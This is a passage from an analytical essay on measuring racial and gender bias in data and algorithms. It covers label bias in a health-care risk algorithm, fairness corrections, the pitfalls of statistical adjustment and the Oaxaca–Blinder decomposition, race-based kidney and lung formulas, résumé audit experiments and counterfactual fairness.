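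The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable".

This is strong evidence that numbers can be used to serve justice, but it does not show that the correction was neutral, because somebody still had to decide what the programme was for. On 25 October 2019, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software. They called on Optum to stop using it or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it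 was designed to do", as GovTech reported. Both sides could accept every number in the study, since they disagreed about what the software should predict. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves thought predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because the programmes aim partly to save money.

The result of a validity check also depends on what cost is supposed to measure. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity assessment would have approved the model, because cost is a good measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach use the same case to show that validity checks can catch the problem if cost is meant to measure how much care people need, since patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy.

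The new label is also flawed, because a chronic condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgment and access to care as well as disease. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, counting diagnoses will still understate those patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking blood pressure and laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. But they counted everyone who identified as Black as one group, which they acknowledge prevented them from studying overlapping racial and ethnic identities.

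Later researchers have tried to make the choice of label easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returns to the same cost problem and tests a tool called AEquity, which could identify the least biased of the three labels using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. But the tool can only compare labels that a hospital already records, and someone has to decide which disparities count as bias.

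Hospitals may have to do more of this checking themselves as the US government narrows its own requirements. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) gives them a checklist for auditing a tool before they buy it. Runquist adds that the evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

### Two assumptions, two corrections

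Nobody can directly measure a defendant's tendency to reoffend, so an analyst has to assume something about how the records relate to it. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe two common assumptions, which they call worldviews.

The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that the data closely reflect the qualities that matter. A college that assumes this can trust test scores and grades, and acts fairly if it treats applicants with similar records similarly. The "we're all equal" assumption is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of those qualities, so any large gap in the data is a distortion. The college should then make its decisions similar across groups. Friedler and colleagues point to research suggesting that the verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American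 students, which would be a reason to distrust the scores.

Either approach can do harm if its assumptions are false. If two groups of applicants differ in ability and the college equalises their admission rates, some abler applicants lose their places to less able ones. Friedler and colleagues count this as discrimination against the better-performing group. If the test distorts one group's scores and the college trusts them, its admission decisions reproduce the distortion.

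The groups may also differ in both offending and policing. If 40% of group A offend and half of them are caught, while 30% of group B offend and a third of them are caught, the records will again show 20% and 10%. Assuming either equal offending or equal policing would then give the wrong correction. Friedler and colleagues accept that bias can widen an existing gap, but say that people who suspect bias often assume equality because they cannot observe the truth. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the same reason for making such assumptions about reoffending.

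"We're all equal" can also mean two things. It can mean that the groups have equal ability today, or that they differ because of unequal schools and a college should ignore differences beyond applicants' control. Friedler and colleagues treat the two versions as one assumption because they lead to the same mathematics. But evidence could refute the first, at least in principle, whereas the second is a judgment about what applicants deserve. An analyst who writes only "we assume equal base rates" leaves readers unsure which version the analyst means.

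### When a correction can recover the truth

Defenders of statistical correction can reply that stating an assumption lets them work out exactly what a correction will achieve. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness rule can sometimes recover the most accurate possible decisions from badly biased records, which gives even someone who cares only about accuracy a reason to consider using one.

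One of their examples is a biased hiring manager who has rated 800 candidates, 600 from group A and 200 from group B. The best possible hiring rule would accept half of each group and be wrong about 10% of the candidates it accepts and 10% of those it rejects. The manager rated group A accurately but marked a random 60% of the good candidates in group B as bad.

The best rule would accept 100 people from group B, 90 of whom are good candidates. The manager recorded 54 of those 90 as bad, so the records contain 36 good ratings and 64 bad ones. An algorithm that only minimises recorded errors will reject all 100, because rejecting them produces 36 recorded errors and accepting them produces 64. It will also reject the rest of group B, since almost all of them have bad ratings.

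Blum and Stangl add a requirement called equal opportunity: the algorithm must accept the same share of the recorded good candidates in each group. If it rejects everyone in group B, it must also reject everyone in group A. The best rule would accept 300 people from group A, of whom 270 are good and 30 bad. Rejecting them would add 240 errors to avoid 28, so the algorithm does better by accepting the right people from both groups. It therefore recovers the best rule without any correction to the ratings.

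This works because the manager's errors were random. The good candidates in group B who kept their good ratings are a fair sample of all its good candidates, and the best rule accepts 90% of them, the same share as in group A. The proof relies on these conditions:

1. The best rule accepts the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate in each, so the groups have equal base rates.
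2. The records for group A are accurate.
3. The labelling errors turn good candidates in group B into bad ones, never the reverse, and do so at random.
4. Group A is large enough, and the best rule accurate enough, to outweigh the errors in group B.
5. There is unlimited data.

For labelling errors alone, the fourth condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where r is group B's share of the candidates, η is the best rule's error rate and ν is the share of good candidates in group B whom the manager marked as bad. In the example, r = 0.25, η = 0.1 and ν = 0.6, so the left side is 0.53 and the correction works. With 200 candidates from group A and 600 from group B, it falls to −0.01. Rejecting everyone would then save 84 recorded errors in group B and add only 80 in group A, so the algorithm would hire nobody.

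Unequal base rates cause a different failure. If the best rule accepted only 20% of group B and the error rate were still 10%, it would accept about 69% of that group's good candidates, compared with 90% in group A. This rule would violate equal opportunity even though it is the most accurate one. The guarantee also fails if the manager's errors are not random. A manager who underrates the women in group B but not the men has a different error rate for each, and treating group B as a single group hides the difference.

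The right correction also depends on how the records went wrong. Under equalised odds, a stricter requirement, the algorithm must also accept an equal share of each group's bad candidates. Blum and Stangl show that this requirement can recover the best rule when good candidates from group B are missing from the records, but not when the manager has mislabelled them. Reweighting the data works for either problem alone but can fail when both occur.

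So the defenders are right that correction can recover the truth, but whether it does in practice depends on facts that the biased records do not contain. Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they cite evidence that groups commit some offences at similar rates while police arrest their members at very different rates. In such cases, people who disagree about fairness could accept the correction if they accepted the evidence and agreed on which offences to count.

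### Recent work on biased labels

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) relax some of these conditions. They call Blum and Stangl's data "stylized" and extend the result to any data distribution for which the most accurate rule is already fair and robust. This covers many more situations, but a user who has seen only biased data needs some reason to believe that the most accurate rule is fair.

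*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a method in which users make their assumptions explicit by writing a short program that describes how bias entered the data. For biased labels, they state the probability of each recorded label given the true label and the person's group. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, this takes four numbers. In the arrest example, these would be each group's detection rate and wrongful arrest rate. Users need only two numbers if they assume, as Blum and Stangl do, that the labels for one group are always correct.

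In experiments that varied the amount of label bias, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that it made models much less fair when other features, such as a postcode, strongly indicated which group a person belonged to. When they did not, as in the COMPAS data, even the maximum added bias made no significant difference on the fairness metric used. A model that can't tell the groups apart has trouble learning to treat them differently. Practitioners can check how strongly the features indicate group membership without knowing the true labels, although removing those features will not repair the labels. The COMPAS result is also weak evidence about bias already in the data, because the original labels were records of arrests.

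## What statistical adjustment removes

Even when the categories and labels are accurate, a raw difference between two groups can mislead, because the groups may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Adjustment, also called controlling for other factors, estimates what the difference would be if the groups were alike in those factors.

Suppose ambulance crews treat 1,000 agitated patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, and physically restrain some of them.

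| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 24 of 600 restrained (4%) | 12 of 400 restrained (3%) |
| Women | 8 of 400 restrained (2%) | 6 of 600 restrained (1%) |
| Everyone | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The raw gap is 1.4 percentage points. Part of it arises because crews restrain men more often and group A contains more men. To adjust for sex, an analyst gives both groups the same mix, such as half men and half women. Group A's rate becomes 3% and group B's 2%, so the gap shrinks to 1 point.

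Regression does this for many factors at once by fitting a formula to the data. With only sex to adjust for, the formula is

restraint rate = 1% + 1% × (in group A) + 2% × (male),

where each bracket equals one if the description is true and zero if it is not. The adjusted gap is the number in front of "in group A".

### Confounders and pathway factors

If the table's rows were labelled "police at the scene" and "no police" instead of "men" and "women", with every number the same, adjustment would still reduce the gap from 1.4 points to 1. But if the police are present more often for group A because they patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily, the 0.4 points removed are part of the harm that unequal policing does to group A, and the adjustment has hidden them.

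In the first version, sex is a confounder, a factor that affects the outcome and differs between the groups for reasons unrelated to the unequal treatment under study. In the second, police presence is a mediator, because it lies on the path from discrimination to the outcome. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so an analyst needs outside knowledge to tell a confounder from a mediator.

Chang-Sing, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Patient Restraint in Emergency Departments* that transport by police may account for 11% of the excess use of physical restraint on Black patients. A study that adjusted for police transport would leave that share out of the disparity it reported.

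The layoffs at General Motors are a more extreme example. An analyst who adjusted for hiring date would have found no remaining gap between Black women and other workers, and would have missed the effect of the company's earlier exclusions.

Loux and Wankum (2026), in *Does race have confounders?*, argue that education, income and existing illnesses, which researchers routinely adjust for, are often pathway factors in studies of race and health. Adjusting for them usually makes the overall effect of race look too small. Strictly speaking, a confounder must influence both the supposed cause and the outcome, and hardly anything in adults' lives could have influenced the race others assigned them at birth. Loux and Wankum's main candidate for a confounder is the race of a person's parents. But few people have a different recorded race from their parents, so adjusting for it leaves too few people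 to compare.

Adjusting for a pathway factor can even reverse a gap. Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women with the same distribution of ability, but promotes men who are good and women only if they are excellent.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 20 excellent workers | Managers on $40 an hour | Managers on $40 an hour |
| 30 good workers | Managers on $30 an hour | Staff on $20 an hour |
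| 50 ordinary workers | Staff on $20 an hour | Staff on $20 an hour |
| Average pay of everyone | $27 | $24 |
| Average pay of managers | $34 | $40 |

Men at the company earn $3 more than women on average. After adjustment for rank, women appear better paid, earning the same as men in staff jobs and $6 more in management. The women managers earn more only because the company did not promote women who were merely good. Scientific American's *How to Study Racial Disparities* warns that controlling for almost any socioeconomic or health variable can seriously bias a study of race.

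### What an adjustment excuses

*The Race Variable* (2025), by the epidemiologist Jay Kaufman, is about how researchers produce statistics on racial disparities. A major premise is that researchers make statistical adjustments for ethical reasons that readers, and often the analysts themselves, never see discussed. In a post about the book, *Jay S. Kaufman on The Race Variable*, he illustrates this with a study of patients in mental health crises.

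That study is McAdam, Prins and colleagues (2025), *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Prehospital Restraint Use and Sedation*. Its data are ambulance crews' records from 2022, not emergency room visits as Kaufman describes them. About 53,500 of the roughly 12 million encounters in the full database were behavioural emergencies, and crews used restraint, sedation or both in 7.1% of these. McAdam and colleagues reported that Black patients had 30% higher odds than white patients of receiving both, with a margin of error from 9% to 55%.

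Kaufman went back to the study's raw counts, which showed that crews both restrained and sedated 1.9% of Black patients and 1.0% of white patients. The ratio of the odds is

(0.019 / 0.981) ÷ (0.010 / 0.990) ≈ 1.9,

so Black patients' odds were about 90% higher. The lower figure of 30% is an estimate for groups with the same age, sex, weight, incident location, urban or rural setting, and use of alcohol or drugs.

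Kaufman writes that adjusting for a factor serves to "excuse" it, so the part of the gap associated with that factor no longer counts as racial disparity. Few people would object to excusing age. Excusing the difference between urban and rural patients is harder to defend, because where people live is closely related to race. Excusing alcohol and drug use is harder still, because substance use may give crews a medical reason to sedate someone but may also reflect unequal access to treatment. A figure adjusted for substance use describes a world in which the groups do not differ in it, and Kaufman asks, "Which world should we care about?"

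The post does not show which adjustment shrank the gap between Black and white patients most. Its figures on sex compare Black patients with Asian patients, and its figures on substance use compare white patients with Native Americans. The adjusted figure is easier to defend if most of the reduction came from sex and age than if it came from location. If researchers published the raw gap and then added the factors one at a time, readers could see which adjustment mattered most.

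Kaufman does not want researchers to give up adjustment. His earlier article, *Statistics, Adjusted Statistics, and Maladjusted Statistics* (2017), calls it a powerful and useful tool that becomes hazardous when people mistake the model's imaginary world for the real one.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in EMS Use of Restraints and Sedation* (Bongiorno, Peters and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of ambulance records, covering 661,307 behavioural emergencies from 2021. It allows something close to a step-by-step comparison. The first row below comes from the study's raw counts and the others from its models.

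| Odds of restraint, sedation or both, compared with white patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 32% higher | 83% higher |
| Allowing for which ambulance agency responded | 24% higher | 11% higher |
| Also adjusting for age, gender, urban location and the neighbourhood's racial make-up | 17% higher | No significant difference |

Most of the gap for Hispanic patients disappears once the model adjusts for the ambulance agency. This suggests that Hispanic patients more often get agencies that restrain or sedate many patients, whatever their ethnicity. Comparing patients within the same agency tests whether crews treat Hispanic and white patients differently, and shows little difference. That comparison should not be used to judge whether Hispanic people run a higher risk when they call an ambulance, because it removes the part of the risk that comes from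 the agency.

Bongiorno and colleagues adjusted for the neighbourhood's racial make-up to account for structural factors and possible bias. The adjustment also removes from the results any extra risk patients face because they live in a minority neighbourhood. They describe a similar result from hospitals, where Black patients' higher odds of sedation were no longer significant after researchers accounted for each hospital's racial composition. Hospitals with more Black patients sedated more people. This may mean that individual doctors did not treat their own patients unequally, but it does not make the overall pattern fair.

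### Splitting a pay gap in two

Economists often divide a gap into a part that the adjustment explains and a part that it does not. The usual method for pay is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the decomposition generalises a method for comparing death rates that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955.

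The analyst first fits a pay rule for each group. With experience as the only factor,

men's pay = a<sub>M</sub> + b<sub>M</sub> × experience,
women's pay = a<sub>W</sub> + b<sub>W</sub> × experience,

where a is starting pay and b is the reward for each year. If X<sub>M</sub> and X<sub>W</sub> are men's and women's average experience, the gap in average pay is

gap = (a<sub>M</sub> + b<sub>M</sub>X<sub>M</sub>) − (a<sub>W</sub> + b<sub>W</sub>X<sub>W</sub>).

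The next step is to add and subtract a<sub>M</sub> + b<sub>M</sub>X<sub>W</sub>, which is what women would earn on average under the men's rule. This leaves the total unchanged but allows the analyst to regroup the terms:

gap = b<sub>M</sub>(X<sub>M</sub> − X<sub>W</sub>) + [(a<sub>M</sub> − a<sub>W</sub>) + (b<sub>M</sub> − b<sub>W</sub>)X<sub>W</sub>].

The first term is the "explained" part, which comes from men's greater experience. The expression in square brackets is the "unexplained" part. It comes from the different pay rules, and many people read it as discrimination.

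Suppose men earn $10 an hour plus $2 for each year of experience and have 10 years on average, while women earn $10 plus $1 a year and have 5 years. Men average $30 an hour and women $15, a gap of $15. How much of that gap is attributed to experience depends on whether the analyst values men's five extra years at the men's rate of $2 or the women's rate of $1.

| Pay rule used to value experience | Explained | Unexplained |
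|---|---|---|
| Men's ($2 a year) | 2 × 5 = $10 | (2 − 1) × 5 = $5 |
| Women's ($1 a year) | 1 × 5 = $5 | (2 − 1) × 10 = $10 |
| Average of the two ($1.50 a year) | 1.5 × 5 = $7.50 | $7.50 |

The apparent discrimination doubles from $5 to $10 although nobody's pay has changed. The disputed $5 comes from multiplying the extra dollar men earn per year of experience by their five extra years. It exists only because women both have less experience and earn less for each year of it, so an analyst cannot assign it to either cause alone. An analyst who compares Black women, Black men, white women and white men has four pay rules to choose from.

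The choice of pay rates also matters with real data. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* uses an American example in which men earned about 26% more than women. At women's pay rates, a woman with the average man's characteristics would earn 22% more than the average woman, so differences in characteristics seem to explain most of the gap. At men's rates they explain much less, which leaves a much larger unexplained part. In the invented example, men's rates explained more, so an analyst cannot assume that the same choice always gives the lower estimate of discrimination.

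IZA World of Labor suggests using a weighted average of the two rules, which it expects to be closer to the truth, because men's pay as well as women's might change if employers stopped discriminating. That is plausible, but nobody has observed the pay rule of a labour market without discrimination, and data from the present market cannot confirm that the rule lies at any particular point between the two.

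Neither the explained nor the unexplained part has a fixed meaning. The unexplained part includes the effect of everything the analyst did not measure, as *A detailed explanation and graphical representation of the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition method* points out, so it can overstate discrimination. It can also understate discrimination. If women expect unfair treatment and only the most able take jobs, the women in the data will be more able than the men, so even equal pay would underpay them. In health research, *Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026) interprets the unexplained part as "differential vulnerability", meaning that the same circumstances may affect some groups more than others. The explained part may itself be unjust. If women have five fewer years of experience because employers refused to hire them, the method attributes the resulting difference in pay to experience.

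### Corrections that use race itself

In all these examples, race or gender defines the groups, and the analyst adjusts for something else. Some corrections instead include group membership in the formula, so two people with identical results get different scores.

England's contextual value-added scores were meant to judge schools fairly by comparing pupils' progress with the usual progress of pupils from similar backgrounds, including ethnicity. Suppose that, among pupils with the same earlier marks, White British pupils nationally average 50 points in their exams and Black Caribbean pupils average 45. A school whose pupils match those averages has met expectations for both groups, so the five-point gap between them does not lower its score.

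A school could still do well by closing the gap, because its Black Caribbean pupils would then exceed expectations by five points. But the method can only detect differences between schools. If every school in the country failed Black Caribbean pupils to the same degree, that failure would become the expected result and no school would lose marks for it. Gillborn and colleagues draw on the education researcher Alice Bradbury, who objects that the formula, whichever groups it favours, makes ethnicity a legitimate reason to expect more or less progress from a child.

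The government later dropped the measure. From 2016 its main measure for secondary schools, Progress 8, compared pupils only with others who had similar earlier results. This also has a drawback, because a school with many disadvantaged pupils may score badly for reasons outside its control. In *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019), the epidemiologist John Jackson describes the same problem in clinics. If a regulator ranks clinics without allowing for how ill their patients are, clinics have a reason to avoid the sickest patients.

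Expectations based on race have also determined who received money. When retired American football players claimed compensation for brain injuries, some doctors compared their test scores with norms that had a lower expected average for Black men. A Black player therefore needed a worse result than a white player to qualify. According to *Statistical Discrimination* (Starr, 2023), some doctors said that the settlement's administrators had pushed them to use these norms, and the National Football League appealed many claims in which doctors had not used them. In 2021, the league agreed to end the practice. Starr calls the league's defence of it cynical but grants that race-specific norms had long been common in medicine.

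Doctors assess lung function, for example, by comparing how much air a patient can blow out with the amount they expect for someone of the same age, sex and height. For decades they expected less from Black patients. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using the same standard for all races. James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the change would raise the number of Black Americans classified as having one broad type of lung impairment by 141% and lower the number of white Americans by 69%. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. The change could also disqualify some Black applicants from jobs that require healthy lungs, such as firefighting, or make surgeons more reluctant to operate on some Black patients. The old and new standards predicted symptoms and deaths about equally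 well, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either.

The statistical case for a race term is stronger in kidney tests, because doctors can check the estimate against a direct measurement. The usual blood test measures creatinine, a waste product from muscle, and a formula converts the result into an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.16 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured kidney function than others with the same creatinine level.

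American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A patient whose estimate is 18 before the race term is applied would qualify at once if the clinic recorded them as white. If it recorded them as Black, the formula would raise the estimate to 20.9, and they would have to wait until their kidneys got worse.

In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that does not use race. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared its estimates and those of the older formula, which did use race, with direct measurements of kidney function.

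| Typical error in estimated kidney function | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Removing race did not remove the statistical bias. The errors for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, and the errors for everyone else grew. Whether this is an improvement depends on which errors do more harm. Overestimates can delay a referral or transplant, while underestimates can lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug and can stop a healthy person from donating a kidney. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups, which is a better solution than choosing between the two formulas.

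The US transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022 and then told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received an average of about two years' credit. Because there are too few kidneys, moving these patients up the list also moved others down.

Supporters of race terms argue that race stands in for health factors the doctor does not know. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, the Harvard historian of medicine David Jones replies that such tools force doctors to sort patients into categories like Black and white. Jones asks whether Barack Obama, who has a white mother, should get the same adjustment as someone with two Black parents. The kidney formula either multiplied a patient's result by the full 1.16 or made no adjustment for race.

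### Stating the question first

Defenders of adjustment can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that an adjusted figure is legitimate if researchers state the question it answers. A published reply to Loux and Wankum (2026) makes this argument, noting that without a clear research question, nobody can know which variables are confounders or whether to adjust.

Jackson turns the idea into a procedure. Before calculating anything, researchers decide which differences between groups are "allowable", meaning that they count as fair reasons for a difference in the outcome. They then compare people who are alike in those respects and average the results:

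disparity = Σ P(a) × [E(Y | Black, a) − E(Y | white, a)],

where Y is the outcome, a is a combination of allowable factors such as being a 60-year-old woman, P(a) is the share of the whole population with that combination, and E is an average.

Jackson considers a health system that wants to reduce the racial gap in uncontrolled high blood pressure by changing how doctors decide whether to intensify treatment. A factor can be a fair basis for that decision but an unfair reason for worse health, so Jackson judges each factor separately on those two questions.

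| Factor | Excuse it when measuring the gap in health? | Let it guide treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Yes | Yes |
| Current blood pressure and diabetes | No | Yes |
| Education and private insurance | No | No |

Diabetes should affect a doctor's decision, but if Black patients have higher rates of diabetes because they had worse access to care, those rates should not excuse their worse health. Researchers still include education and insurance in the calculation to separate the effect of treatment from other influences, but these variables do not reduce the reported gap.

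Adjustment can also reveal injustice that raw figures hide. In Jackson's example, Black patients are younger than white patients, and younger people usually find it easier to control their blood pressure. Without an adjustment for age, the raw figures would understate the unjust gap. Reporting only raw figures would therefore be no more neutral than adjusting for everything.

These choices are implicit in common methods. When researchers apply the standard Oaxaca–Blinder method to this case, they treat no factor as allowable. The hypothetical intervention then equalises treatment rates between Black and white patients regardless of their blood pressure, which no doctor would do. Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* that even some recent methods do not account for this issue.

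This is a good defence of adjustment, but it means giving up the claim to neutrality. Jackson acknowledges that the choice of allowable factors expresses value judgments about equity, and gives reasons why people might disagree even about age and sex. Adjustment also requires causal assumptions that researchers cannot confirm from the data, chiefly that they have measured everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. But people who disagree can see exactly which factor they disagree about and recalculate the gap with their own choice.

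In research funding, the racial gap that remains after adjustment depends on which variables are adjusted for. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks reviewers to score grant proposals, and panels then discuss roughly the best-scoring half. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, found that panels discussed 56.4% of proposals from white researchers and 43.9% of those from Black researchers. They estimated that giving both groups the same distribution of preliminary scores would reduce this 12.5-point gap to 0.1 points, while equalising career stage, degree and the institution's funding level would barely change it.

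An official who treated the reviewers' scores as a fair measure of merit could conclude that the NIH selects proposals without regard to race. Prakash and colleagues treat the scores as a pathway factor and conclude that reformers should find out why Black researchers get worse ones. The reviewers saw applicants' names and institutions, so bias could have affected the scores, but so could differences in the proposals that stem from unequal funding or mentoring. Adjusting for the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

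## Measuring the causal effect of race or gender

Comparisons like the one at the NIH are hard to interpret because Black and white researchers submit different proposals. An experimenter can avoid this problem by sending out the same document under different names. Such experiments apply the counterfactual test of discrimination, which is whether a decision would have changed if only the person's race had been different. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US appeals court called this the central question in any employment discrimination case.

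### The résumé experiment

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The two economists sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers for jobs in sales, clerical work, administrative support and customer service.

The researchers took real résumés from job websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted them by quality. They strengthened the better ones by adding, for example, a certificate or a foreign language. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two better and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They also assigned home addresses at random.

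They found the names in Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, looking for first names much more common among babies of one race. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check, because many people did not take them for Black names.

Résumés with white names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black names got about one for every 15, so white names got 50% more callbacks. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did. Among résumés with white names, better ones got nearly 30% more callbacks than weaker ones, but résumé quality made less difference for Black names.

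Differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap, since Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random. But they randomised names, not race, and acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how a name sounds. Because a name might also suggest social class, they compared callbacks with the education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relationship. The experiment did not establish employers' motives. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the gap could reflect prejudice or a belief that race signals lower productivity.

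### The same test for algorithms

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, brought the test into machine learning. They call a decision fair to someone if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. A prediction Ŷ meets this standard if

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub> = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub> = y | X = x, A = a),

where A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on record about the person, and A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and recalculating whatever it affects. The résumé experiment kept the résumé the same. Here the résumé may change too, because a person of another race might have gone to a different school.

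Suppose white applicants to a college score 10 points higher on a test than equally able Black applicants. Better-funded schools account for six of those points and more advanced courses for four. A Black applicant scores 70 and a white applicant 78. To work out what the Black applicant would have scored if white, a modeller infers the applicant's ability from the 70, switches race to white and recalculates the score as 80. A counterfactually fair college would therefore prefer the Black applicant.

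Someone might object that advanced courses leave students better prepared, whatever the reason they took them. Path-specific methods allow for this by having the modeller label each causal path from race to the decision as fair or unfair, and remove only the effects along unfair paths.

| Paths the college treats as unfair | Black applicant | White applicant | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
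| Neither | 70 | 78 | White applicant |
| School funding | 76 | 78 | White applicant |
| School funding and advanced courses | 80 | 78 | Black applicant |

Every row uses the same applicants, test and causal model, so the ranking depends on whether the college considers it fair to reward advanced courses.

Agreeing on the unfair paths may not be enough either. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), the philosopher Lily Hu imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7, and asks what his white counterpart Greg would have. Greg might also have 3.7, as in the résumé experiment. He might have 3.9 if the modeller adds the average racial gap at Jamal's school, or 3.82 if he attends a mostly white school and the modeller uses the national gap. Both gaps could be accurate, and the modeller would still have to decide which one is fair to Jamal. As *The Use and Misuse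 of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out, anyone who uses the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider.

Researchers also disagree about whether the causal approach adds much. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, a much simpler rule that requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. In the college example, if ability has the same distribution in both groups, ignoring the 10 points will equalise admission rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. An algorithm can satisfy demographic parity and still be counterfactually unfair to individuals. A college that admitted the best tenth of its white applicants and the worst tenth of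 its Black applicants would satisfy demographic parity, but it would reject able Black applicants whom it would have admitted had they been white. The 2024 paper accepts that students admitted under counterfactual fairness may still face worse odds of graduating, because the world outside the admissions office remains unfair. It also concedes that the main disagreements are about society rather than technology.

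### The constructivist objection

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in four steps that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong, not just hard to apply.

1. The test changes a person's race and keeps everything else the same.
2. Race is a social construct. It consists partly of social relations and meanings, such as how institutions treat a group and what other people expect of its members.
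3. Nobody can change a person's race while keeping those relations and meanings the same, because they are part of what is supposed to change.
4. An experimenter who changes only skin colour or a name has therefore changed a sign of race, and has to explain why responses to that sign amount to racial discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss that people step aside because the wearer is a Royal, and that the cape has its effect only because of the ranking behind it. Kohler-Hausmann also treats discrimination as a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. Finding a cause is therefore not enough to identify discrimination, because someone must also explain what makes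 the treatment wrong.

Many social scientists try to avoid the difficulty by studying the perception of race, since a prosecutor can believe that a defendant is Black or white while the case file stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving race involves more than seeing skin colour. It also brings to mind expectations about where someone lives or how often the police stop them, and these affect how the prosecutor interprets everything else in the file. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black.

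Making two files identical may make the people in them less alike. If a prosecutor reads that a Black man and a white man were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the location will seem ordinary for the Black man and surprising for the white man.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their recorded charges, prior arrests and other details matched. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that race had little effect on charging decisions. But if the police catch Black offenders twice as often as white ones, two prior arrests suggest twice as many offences by a white defendant as by a Black one. A prosecutor who treats their records alike is then as harsh on the Black defendant as on a white defendant who has probably offended twice as often.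 Whether that is discrimination depends on how prosecutors ought to treat people whom the police have treated unequally, and more charging data would not settle that.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who test for discrimination to state what they take race to be, and what they think fair treatment requires given what race is. They do not say that researchers should stop testing.

### Direct and indirect effects

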